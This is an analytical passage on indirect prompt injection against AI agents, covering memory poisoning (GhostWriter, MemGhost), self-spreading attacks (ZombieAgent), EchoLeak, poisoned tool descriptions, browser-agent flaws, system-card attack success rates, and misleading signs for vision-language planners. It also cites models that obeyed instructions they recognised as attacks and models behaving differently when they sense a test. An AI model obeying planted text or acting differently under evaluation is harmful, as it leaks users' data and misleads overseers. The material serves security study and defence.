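Some agents work from pictures of a screen, and Greshake and colleagues built an example in which an image contained the instructions. An attacker can also mislead an agent about what it is looking at. CyberScoop describes researchers who removed the labels and indicators around sensitive information from the interface of Anthropic's assistant Claude, then prompted it to share files with an outside server. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security thought the altered interface was the most sophisticated part of the attack, because the resulting actions looked legitimate from the inside. A filter that checks only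 for suspicious instructions would probably miss such changes.

Tool results are hard to classify because they mix trusted and untrusted data. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on agents that write software. An attacker posted a comment on a public project in a way that made the agent think a maintainer had written it, and the agent ran the attacker's commands. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In another demonstration, a forged tool result led an agent to accept a stranger's code without reviewing it. All three companies acknowledged the reports. An agent that could only suggest changes would have made the same mistake about the comment, but a person could have stopped the commands before they ran.

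### Memory and spread between agents

An agent without memory starts each session with a clean context. Many personal agents now store facts about the user and retrieve them when they seem relevant, so text from an old email can reappear in an unrelated session.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, called GhostWriter. First, the agent saves text that the attacker planted in an email or calendar entry to its long-term memory. Later, perhaps much later, the agent retrieves that text during an ordinary task and trusts it. The attacker needs no access to the agent, the account or the later request. According to Promptfoo's *GhostWriter Persistent Memory Poisoning in Tool-Using Agents*, the planted text entered memory 98% of the time on average, with an activation rate of 60%. The four models tested included GPT-5.4-mini and the much older Llama 3.1 8B, so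 these rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

The delay makes the attack hard to notice. The agent does nothing harmful when it saves the entry, and the attacker's message may no longer be in view when the agent acts on it. The security company Forcepoint gives a hypothetical example in which a travel assistant has stored a false support contact. When the user later asks for help with a trip, the assistant recommends the attacker's company. Researchers have demonstrated the main step of such an attack. The Hacker News' *Data Poisoning* (2026) reports an attack named MemGhost, in which a single email makes an agent save a false fact about the user, conceal the change and give altered answers in later sessions.

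Memory can also widen an agent's attack surface without any new feature, because an agent that keeps notes on what it reads accumulates stored data that an attacker can reach. Whether the notes are dangerous depends on what the agent saves and how much it trusts them. The GhostWriter paper proposes a policy for saving entries and a screen for retrieving them, which together made the attack succeed much less often while keeping the agent useful.

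An agent that can both read and send messages may pass planted text on. Greshake and colleagues foresaw that an email assistant could send the text to other people, or that one application could write it into a memory shared with other applications. The security company Radware later demonstrated a set of attacks on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that users can connect ChatGPT to Gmail, GitHub and other services, and that its memory is on by default. According to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, the attacks could steal data from connected applications, persist by changing the memory, and spread by collecting email contacts from the victim's inbox.

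Whether an attack like this grows or dies out depends on how many further agents each affected agent takes over. If it writes to $k$ people, a share $a$ of them have agents that read the message, and a share $p$ of those agents obey it, the average is

$$R = k\,a\,p$$

With 100 recipients, 20% of whom have such agents, and a 2% chance that each agent obeys, $R$ is 0.4 and the attack soon dies out. At a 10% chance, $R$ is 2 and the number of affected agents doubles with every round until the text reaches agents that have already received it. These numbers are made up, but they show that when many people use agents, an attack can spread widely at a failure rate that would otherwise be harmless. Supervision matters here because an affected agent will probably reach far fewer than 100 people if its user has to approve outgoing messages.

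Messages between agents, like advice from the remote staff of driverless cars, can be wrong even when the sender is genuine. An agent may send a wrong message because someone has misled it.

### Four demonstrations

EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the research group Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025, began with an email. Copilot answers questions about a company's mail and files, so it already had permission to read the data the attacker wanted. Text planted in the email could make Copilot reveal confidential information without the user clicking anything. Hive Security reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and describes EchoLeak as the first such "zero-click" attack demonstrated on an AI system in commercial use. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and knew of no affected customers. The attack needed only a channel open to strangers and access to private data. Copilot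 did not have to work unattended for hours or have authority to spend money, so EchoLeak is better evidence about the risks of channels and permissions than about those of autonomy in the strict sense.

Another demonstration, which rawveg recalls in *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*, used the description of a tool. An agent reads the descriptions of its tools before it does anything else, and users seldom see them in full. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs offered a coding agent a tool that appeared only to add two numbers, but hid instructions in its description. The agent used its permission to read the user's files to collect a private login key, then passed the key to the tool. Everyone who connects such a tool is exposed for as long as it stays connected, and its maker can also change the description after users have come to trust the tool.

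In July 2026, Manifold Security reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail and calendar, and it starts one when the user clicks. It did not check that a person had made the click, so any other extension that could run a script on Claude's website could start these tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). The attacker did not need to manipulate the model, because the flaw was in the conventional software around it.

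This flaw allows an unusually clean comparison between a supervised and an unsupervised agent, because the entry point, tasks and accounts are the same and only the supervision differs. By default, Claude asks the user to approve the task first, and TechRadar gives the flaw a severity of 7.7 out of 10 in that mode. The severity rises to 9.6 if the user has let Claude act without approval. These scores are expert ratings and do not measure how often attacks succeed, but they show that autonomy can make an attack worse without adding a new attack channel.

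*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups this case with three other pieces of research from about ten days in July, including work on poisoned memory. The security company Adversa AI traces them all to agents that had access to private data, read untrusted content and could communicate with the outside world. Stealing data is much harder when an agent lacks any one of these.

In August 2026, the security company Zenity showed how much damage an attack can do when an agent has access to many accounts. According to CTech, a malicious email led Claude in Chrome to extract Gmail data, share the user's Google Drive with the attacker, and compromise accounts including Slack. A calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser to open local files and steal credentials, and gave the researchers control of the user's password manager account. Zenity sells protection against such attacks, so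 it has reason to pick striking examples. But the entry points were ordinary messages like the one in EchoLeak, and most of the additional damage came from what the agents had permission to access.

### Planted instructions in the wild

All these cases were demonstrations by researchers. The best evidence of what other people are doing comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. After automatic grouping and manual checks, 15,387 planted instructions remained.

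In Common Crawl, they were on 9,676 pages, or roughly one address in 124,000. An agent that opened 1,000 random addresses a day would come across one such page about every four months. But real agents do not choose addresses at random, and the rate was higher on some kinds of site, including job boards and shops. The true number of pages is also higher, because the search could find only explicit wording that resembled known examples.

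The table shows the purposes that the team identified. The shares add up to more than 100% because one instruction can serve several purposes.

| Purpose | Instructions | Share of all | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or make its output useless | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
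| Replace the task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 websites in their collection must have both disruptive and protective instructions. Much of the disruption is therefore probably the work of site owners who want to stop AI companies from copying their pages. That is unwelcome to the companies but quite different from trying to rob an agent's user. The 157 disruptive instructions meant to make a system run harmful commands come closer to such an attack.

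The team tested 100 of the instructions by giving each to 13 models in four page formats and asking for a summary of the page. The models followed the planted instruction in only 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, probably because that format removed the signs that the instruction had been invisible on the page. In six runs, a model recognised the instruction as an attack and obeyed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test does not show what an agent would have done after following the instruction.

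Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI systems away, and only a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious injections were crude, and some looked like experiments by the site's owner. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase may be small. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint, which made its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases, but site owners copying a protective snippet from one another would produce the same pattern.

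Searches of the public web miss the channels that the demonstrations exploited most successfully. Common Crawl contains no private email, calendars or company documents, and little social media. A website can also show its planted text only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page. The low numbers are therefore mildly reassuring about ordinary browsing but are very weak evidence about an agent that reads its user's inbox. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents.

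## Measured attack success across channels and models

The planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected from real web pages rarely worked, but few of them appear to have been serious attacks. Companies that build agents test them against much stronger attacks and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. The attack success rates in these cards range from 0% to 100%.

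Part of that range comes from the choice of unit. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, or the share of scenarios (each one task in one simulated environment) in which at least one attempt does. If an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios and succeeds once in each, the rate is 0.5% of attempts but 100% of scenarios.

### The same model on different channels

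Testing whether wider access raises the success rate requires keeping the model fixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 seems to offer such a comparison. The attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on what has worked. When Opus 4.6 was writing software, Shade never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success in 78.6% of scenarios. With Anthropic's additional safeguards on, the last figure was 57.1%.

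Most of the gap between 0% and 78.6% appears to come from a stronger attacker rather than from the graphical interface. An earlier version of Shade had stopped finding successful attacks on the previous Claude model in the graphical tests, so Anthropic and Gray Swan prepared a stronger version, which produced the 78.6%. With the earlier version, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in the graphical tests was also 0% when the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before it acts. Without extended thinking, the rate was 0.29% for one attempt and 7.14% for 200.

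Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 gives results for four Claude models on three sets of tests. The table shows the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking and had no additional safeguards.

| Model | Coding | Graphical interface | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
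| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

Three of the models were most vulnerable in the browser, but Sonnet 5 was not. Opus 4.8 resisted attacks about equally well when coding and when using a graphical interface, but without extended thinking it was nearly three times as easy to hijack when coding. If the channel alone determined the danger, the channels would presumably rank in the same order for every model. The columns also reflect different attackers, since professional human testers wrote the browser attacks and Shade produced the others.

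Wider access can still raise the overall risk, because an attacker can choose where to attack. If an agent has several channels and an attempt on channel $c$ succeeds with probability $p_c$, an attacker who can reach them all and knows these numbers has a chance per attempt of

$$p_{\text{best}} = \max_c\, p_c$$

Adding a channel can raise an attacker's maximum success rate but can't lower it, provided the model behaves the same on the old channels. On Anthropic's figures, an attacker facing a Mythos 5 agent that only writes code would succeed in 0.45% of attempts. If the agent also had a browser, the attacker could switch to it and succeed in 29.7%. For Opus 5, adding a browser would raise the rate from 0.56% to 3.70%. These are rough comparisons because the tests differ in their attackers and goals. A proper experiment would add one channel or one permission to an otherwise identical agent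 and repeat the same attacks.

### What repeated attempts reveal

As with fake road signs, an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is again

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In the graphical tests, 17.8% of attack attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded. If every attempt had that same independent chance of success, the probability of 200 failures in a row would be about 1 in $10^{17}$. Yet all 200 attempts failed in about a fifth of the scenarios. At least one attempt succeeded in the other 78.6%. Anthropic later gave the number of scenarios in its graphical tests as 14, and 78.6% corresponds to 11 out of 14.

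The likeliest explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. If attempts in scenario $s$ succeed with probability $p_s$, the expected share of the $N$ scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_s)^n\right]$$

When scenarios differ in difficulty, the average success rate over multiple attempts is always lower than the simple formula gives for the average $p$. Extra attempts add little where the attacker has already succeeded, and nothing where the attacker has no chance. For example, suppose the attacker has a 22.7% chance per attempt in 11 scenarios and no chance in the other three. One attempt then succeeds 17.8% of the time on average, as it did against Opus 4.6. Ten attempts succeed in about 73% of the scenarios, and the next 190 add only six percentage points.

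Successful browser attacks on Opus 5 were concentrated in a few scenarios. The testers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and about 48 of the 1,290 attempts (3.70%) succeeded. All of the successes occurred in 11 scenarios, where attacks worked more than 40% of the time on average. If all the scenarios had been equally hard, at least one of the ten attempts would have succeeded in about 31% of them instead of 8.5%.

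What this means for an agent that runs unattended for weeks depends on whether new attempts repeat an old situation or create a new one. Someone who keeps sending an agent similar emails about the same kind of task may be in a nearly hopeless scenario or a nearly certain one, so much of the risk may come with the first few messages. An agent that moves on to different tasks keeps entering new scenarios, and its risk adds up more as the simple formula predicts. If an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over the agent in each attacked task, the chance of at least one success over 50 unrelated tasks is

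$$1-0.98^{50} = 0.64$$

How often an agent meets an attack matters at least as much. By Khodayari and colleagues' count, an agent that opened 1,000 random web addresses a day would find about three pages a year with planted instructions. On a benchmark of strong attacks, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, which would make the yearly risk about 0.6%. An inbox is much riskier, since a stranger can send as many messages as they like. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts also make someone more likely to detect the attacker, though this is less reassuring if nobody reads the agent's logs.

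### How training and classifiers lower the rate

Developers can train a model on tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions, and reward it for completing the user's task without obeying them. This makes the model less likely to follow planted instructions, including ones it hasn't seen before. But the training doesn't create an enforced boundary between instructions and data, so an attack usually still has a small chance of success.

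When Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, which lets it reason for longer, attacks succeeded less often in coding (7.03% of attempts, compared with 17.44% without it) but more often in the browser (31.5%, compared with 17.8%).

Companies therefore add safeguards around the model. Anthropic uses probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, to screen whatever a tool returns before the model can respond to it. The probes flag text that seems to contain planted instructions. Some products also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

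The next table shows in how many scenarios the attackers succeeded at least once, with extended thinking on. The safeguards were probes in the coding and graphical tests, and auto mode in the browser tests.

| Test | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
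| Graphical interface, 200 attempts | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, 10 attempts | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the browser, auto mode cut the number of successful attempts on Opus 4.8 from about 406 of 1,290 to one. Probes were much less effective in the graphical tests, where the success rate on Opus 4.8 fell only from 7.14% to 5.11%. The number of graphical scenarios with at least one successful attempt rose from seven to eight, but this is noise, because the additional scenario had only one success in 200 attempts.

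The figures without safeguards measure the model alone. Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the July browser tests, always runs with probes, even when auto mode is off. The attack success rate for a customer who doesn't use auto mode is therefore probably between the two browser figures.

Earlier safeguards achieved much less. In browser tests of Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Most of the later gain from safeguards therefore came from better detectors.

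If an attack has to fool the model and then get past two layers that miss a share $m_1$ and $m_2$ of attacks, its chance of success is

$$p\,m_1\,m_2$$

If 4% of attacks work on the model, the probes miss a third of those and the classifier misses a tenth of the rest, only 0.13% of attacks succeed. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but an attack that is hard for one layer to detect may also be hard for the other. The false facts in Choi and colleagues' data injection attacks might get past both layers, since they may contain no commands for a detector to find and may lead to actions that a classifier would not flag as suspicious.

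Safeguards also have to avoid interrupting legitimate work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the number of scenarios in which attackers succeeded rose from one to three out of 389, while false alarms in everyday use fell by a factor of 15. Anthropic considered this a good trade-off, and for most users it probably was, because people will want to switch off a safeguard that keeps interrupting harmless tasks.

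### Newer models and wider access

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the share of browser attacks that succeeded against the model alone fell by a factor of 8.5. Opus 5's highest attack success rate on any channel was 3.70%, lower than Opus 4.8's rate of 7.03% at coding. On these tests, replacing an Opus 4.8 coding agent with an Opus 5 agent that could also use a browser and a graphical interface would therefore have made hijacking less likely, despite the wider access.

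Expected harm depends on the attack success rate, the number of attempts and the damage from each success. If the owner of a browser agent responded to the better model by giving it ten times as many tasks that attackers could reach, or access to accounts worth ten times as much, expected harm would be slightly higher than with the old model.

Newer models aren't always harder to hijack. Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 in two of the three settings. With extended thinking, the success rate per attempt rose from 2.34% to 7.03% in coding, and from 0.46% to 7.14% with a graphical interface. Anthropic considers Opus 4.8 the better compromise because it less often mistakes harmless content for an attack. In the browser, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 5.9% against the older Mythos Preview. These two figures come from different system cards, but the tests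 were probably the same, since both cards list 129 browser scenarios and the same result for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model, released on September 22, 2026, as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that it is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. In tests without the usual safeguards, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results don't contradict each other, because refusing a user's malicious request is different from resisting an instruction planted by a stranger. But good injection scores evidently don't show that a model is reluctant to do harm in general.

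Comparisons between companies are scarcer. The most useful recent one is the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 system card. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which were selected because they tended to work on more than one model. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making payments the user didn't intend. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

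| Model | Company | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so it was more likely to work than 15 attempts on Opus 5. The test conditions, if anything, favoured Anthropic's competitors, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. A product that gave GPT-5.6 Luna the same tools as Sol would have the same channels and permissions, but attackers would be more than twice as likely to succeed within 15 attempts.

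These results date from July 2026, and newer models have come out since. They also don't allow a fair comparison with Google, because the attacks came from a competition in which participants had targeted Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of the attacks suited that model. VentureBeat found that Google's earlier system card for Gemini 3 reported improvements over older models but no absolute success rates. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included benchmark scores but did not break down the rates by channel or show how they changed with repeated attempts.

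According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are meant to stop users from misusing the model, which is a different problem from strangers hijacking it. Fable 5.2's gains in coding and reasoning also don't show whether it resists injection better than its predecessors. Mythos 5 was one of Anthropic's most capable models, yet attacks still succeeded in more than half of the browser scenarios when it had no safeguards.

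### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks shows only whether it resists those attacks, and a real attacker who fails can try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was close to zero. Attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

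In Anthropic's own tests, too, attack success rates against the same models rose when the attacks improved. In the graphical tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a 0% success rate until the stronger version of Shade was introduced. It succeeded in 28.0% of single attempts, and in 78.6% of scenarios after 200 attempts. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had a success rate near zero on Anthropic's older browser test, but new attacks devised by professional testers worked in 31.5% of attempts.

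In the coding tests, the original Shade attacker found no successful attacks on Anthropic's latest models, so Gray Swan trained a stronger attacker on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The stronger attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking in 57.5% of scenarios and against Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. Its success rate against Mythos Preview was still 0%.

This history is a reason for caution about Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks in the browser, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated as a possible solution to the problem. Opus 5 achieved that result with auto mode; without it, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. According to Anthropic, the testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to other models, so it seems that nobody tuned them to Opus 5 or to auto mode. Even if the 129 scenarios were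 a random sample of what an agent might meet, zero successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.3% of scenarios.

People can also be more inventive than automated attackers. The benchmark in the table above builds on a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* The competition's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lowest rate, one attempt in 200 worked, which is not much protection against many skilled people who have time to keep trying.

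Anthropic and Gray Swan later ran a one-week competition with cash prizes, in which participants attacked Opus 4.8 and other models without knowing which was which. It had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and the browser. Opus 4.8 ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and ahead of comparable models from other companies. Tests like this come closest to a determined human attacker, but they take time to organise, and Anthropic was still setting up the competition for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

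### Why an attack fails, and who counts it

An attack can fail because the agent ignores the planted instruction or because it isn't capable enough to carry it out. Evtimov and colleagues (2025) called the second case "security by incompetence" and found it in *WASP*, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete the attacker's task. Such an agent would become more dangerous if it were upgraded to a model that was just as likely to follow planted instructions but better at long tasks.

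Anthropic removes part of this effect from its browser tests. For Opus 4.6, it counted only the attacks that the model saw, since a model can't follow instructions on a page it never opens. For Opus 5, it chose scenarios in which the model always sees the attack. A model could still obey the attack but fail to complete it. That probably doesn't explain Opus 5's low rate, because Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at computer use and long tasks.

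Grading can also change the results when the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that an attacker with 100 attempts on an older Gray Swan benchmark had a 63% chance of beating Opus 4.5. The corresponding figure for Opus 4.5 in the Opus 4.6 system card was 16.5%. Anthropic and Gray Swan had found and corrected grading errors, but Anthropic had also stopped including attacks by malicious users, so the errors may not account for the whole difference.

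Some features of the tests make agents look more vulnerable than they would be in practice. In the graphical tests of Opus 4.6, the scenarios were simple, the model could always find the planted text, and the attacker had adapted specifically to Claude. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what an agent is doing or how its owner has set it up. Anthropic expects lower success rates in actual use, which is plausible when the attacker is a stranger who plants text on a public page, but less plausible when the attacker uses the same product and can practise on their own copy.

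A model's ability to recognise a test might have the opposite effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's analysis of its models' internal activity during behavioural tests. The analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These were not injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes behaviour. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it may resist a staged attack and still fall for a similar email in a real inbox.

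## Vehicles and language-model agents compared

A laser aimed at a vehicle's lidar and an instruction planted in an email to a language-model agent both corrupt the system's input. The two attacks differ in most other respects, and those differences affect which defences can work. The table shows how they usually differ.

| | Deceived vehicle sensor | Text planted for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
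| What the attacker changes | a belief about the world | the task |
| Distance | within sight or radio range | any |
| Cost of one more target | high | close to zero |
| Copying the attack | needs equipment and skill | copy and paste |
| Independent checks | other sensors, stored maps | few |
| Time to react | seconds or less | often minutes or hours |
| Usual harm | collision, wrong course, needless stop | stolen data, lost money, false answers |

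All of these contrasts have exceptions.

### False beliefs and false instructions

A false lidar echo changes what a car's software infers about its surroundings but not its goal. The car brakes for a nonexistent wall because braking would be right if the wall were there. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a recent example, in which black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle. By contrast, a planted instruction gives an agent a different goal, such as forwarding a user's mail when she only asked it about a message from her plumber.

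An attacker can also mislead an agent without instructing it. If a shop's page shows a false price, a dot may prepare the refund request its user would want if the price were real. Like a car with a spoofed sensor, the agent pursues the right goal using false information, as in Choi and colleagues' agent data injection attacks.

Cars do take instructions from their surroundings, such as stop signs. But conventional sign-recognition software has a fixed list of signs. If it distinguishes 64 of them, each sign conveys at most $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, and an engineer can check in advance what the car would do in all 64 cases. An attacker can make the software choose the wrong sign from the list but can't add a new one. Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model, which may act on any sentence it reads. Security probably depends less on whether an input changes a belief or a task than on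 how many different actions it can trigger.

### Distance, cost and copying

Suppose an attack costs $F$ to prepare and each of its $N$ targets adds a cost $m$. The average cost per target is

$$\frac{F}{N} + m$$

A lidar attack needs expensive equipment that has to be at the roadside when each car comes past. An attacker can write a web page in an afternoon, and that page can mislead every agent that opens it, however far away the attacker is.

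Satellite navigation is an exception to the pattern for vehicles. A powerful transmitter may be expensive, but it affects every receiver in range at no extra cost, as when jamming affected 140 aircraft between Denmark and Britain. The pattern for text has exceptions too. If an agent reads only a company's internal documents, an attacker first needs an account there or an employee who will upload the attacker's file.

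Sensor attacks are hard to copy partly because they depend on the target's hardware and software. The stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed in 28 of 30 combinations. Anyone can copy a text attack exactly, but it may not have the same effect on another model. The Gray Swan benchmark used the same attacks on every model, and within 15 attempts an attacker was about 22 times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Claude Opus 5.

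### Time to react and kind of harm

At 60 km/h, a car covers 20 metres in 1.2 seconds, so nobody could review its decision to brake. An agent's purchase or outgoing email can usually wait an hour for review. Waiting is also a safer fallback for an agent than stopping is for a car, which another vehicle may hit from behind. But some attacks on vehicles are slow, like the one that gradually drew the Texas group's yacht off course. And an agent that acts without approval can send private data to a stranger before anyone notices.

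Planted text can also cause physical harm without a vehicle. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied smart glasses with a built-in model that describes the scene to the wearer. In one scenario, a visually impaired user asks whether the way ahead is safe, and text placed near a staircase makes the model answer that the ground is flat. Across 12 models, attacks on the glasses succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulation and up to 60% in real settings.

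The glasses have almost no autonomy, because the wearer takes every step. Like the yacht's captain, the wearer is no safeguard, because both rely on the false information. Li and colleagues also tested text in languages the wearer didn't know and text that people can barely see, so even a wearer with good eyesight might not have noticed the attack.

### Why redundancy transfers poorly to text

A real lorry reflects laser light and radio waves and appears in the camera image. To fake one, an attacker normally has to forge each of these signals by a different method, which adds work each time, although some objects can be shaped to fool both camera and lidar. Agreement among web pages is much weaker evidence, because one author can write them all. Putting the same false telephone number for a bank's support line on ten websites may take little more effort than putting it on one.

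An agent often can't tell how many authors its sources have. For example, most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were based on a few templates that appeared on many sites. If an agent takes a vote among such pages, many of them can be wrong for the same reason, and adding more pages doesn't fix that.

A single passage can also influence how a language model treats everything else in its context. Suppose an agent compares prices for a television on five pages, four of which give $300 and one $30. A program that takes the middle value gets $300 whatever the fifth page contains. If a language model reads all five pages together, the fifth can include a claim that the other four are out of date, and the model may disregard them. The nearest equivalent in vehicles is the take-over effect, in which false GPS signals led a car's positioning software to reject its correct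 measurements. That attack required well-timed signals and continuous tracking of the car, whereas the attack on the agent requires only a sentence on a web page. A designer could have the model read each page separately and let ordinary code compare the five prices, but this wouldn't help if one dishonest author wrote three of the pages.

Instructions cause a further problem because they are neither true nor false. A vehicle can use radar to confirm that there is a wall ahead, but an agent can't use web pages, however many it reads, to confirm that the user wants her mail forwarded. It can only usefully compare the instruction with what she asked for.

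Agents do have some independent sources. A dot can check a shop's claim about an earlier purchase against the user's bank statement, which the shop can't edit. As with a vehicle's radar and camera, false input to one doesn't affect the other.

### Planners that read signs

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. In some experimental vehicles and robots, such a model serves as the planner, choosing the next action based on camera images and an order. Any writing in view of the camera becomes part of the planner's input. People regarded prompt injection as a purely digital problem until recently, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026).

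*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested planners for three tasks by digitally adding misleading signs to images. In the landing task, a drone had to choose between an empty rooftop and a crowded one, and the sign described the crowded one as safe. In the driving task, the researchers took real street photographs and added signs that gave the car an order. In the tracking task, a drone was looking for a police car, and the researchers put a false police marking on a civilian car.

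The researchers used two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The table gives the share of images for which the model produced the answer the attacker wanted. The last two columns cover images they had not used to design the signs.

| Task | Model | Images used in the design | New images | New images, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 71.4% | 0% |
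| Drone landing | InternVL | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 81.8% | 81.9% | 2.1% |
| Driving | InternVL | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of up to 95.5% for tracking, but its results show 92.0% and 92.5%. InternVL also made many of these errors without a sign, and in the driving task the sign raised its error rate on new images by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely or never made them without a sign, so the signs caused nearly all of its errors.

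Only the driving signs contained commands. The landing and tracking signs contained false statements, so the highest success rates came from deceiving the model about the world rather than changing its task.

The attacker in these tests knew the vehicle's task and its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. They could not touch the vehicle or see inside the model. This is less than the full access that many attacks on lidar software require, but more than a passer-by would have.

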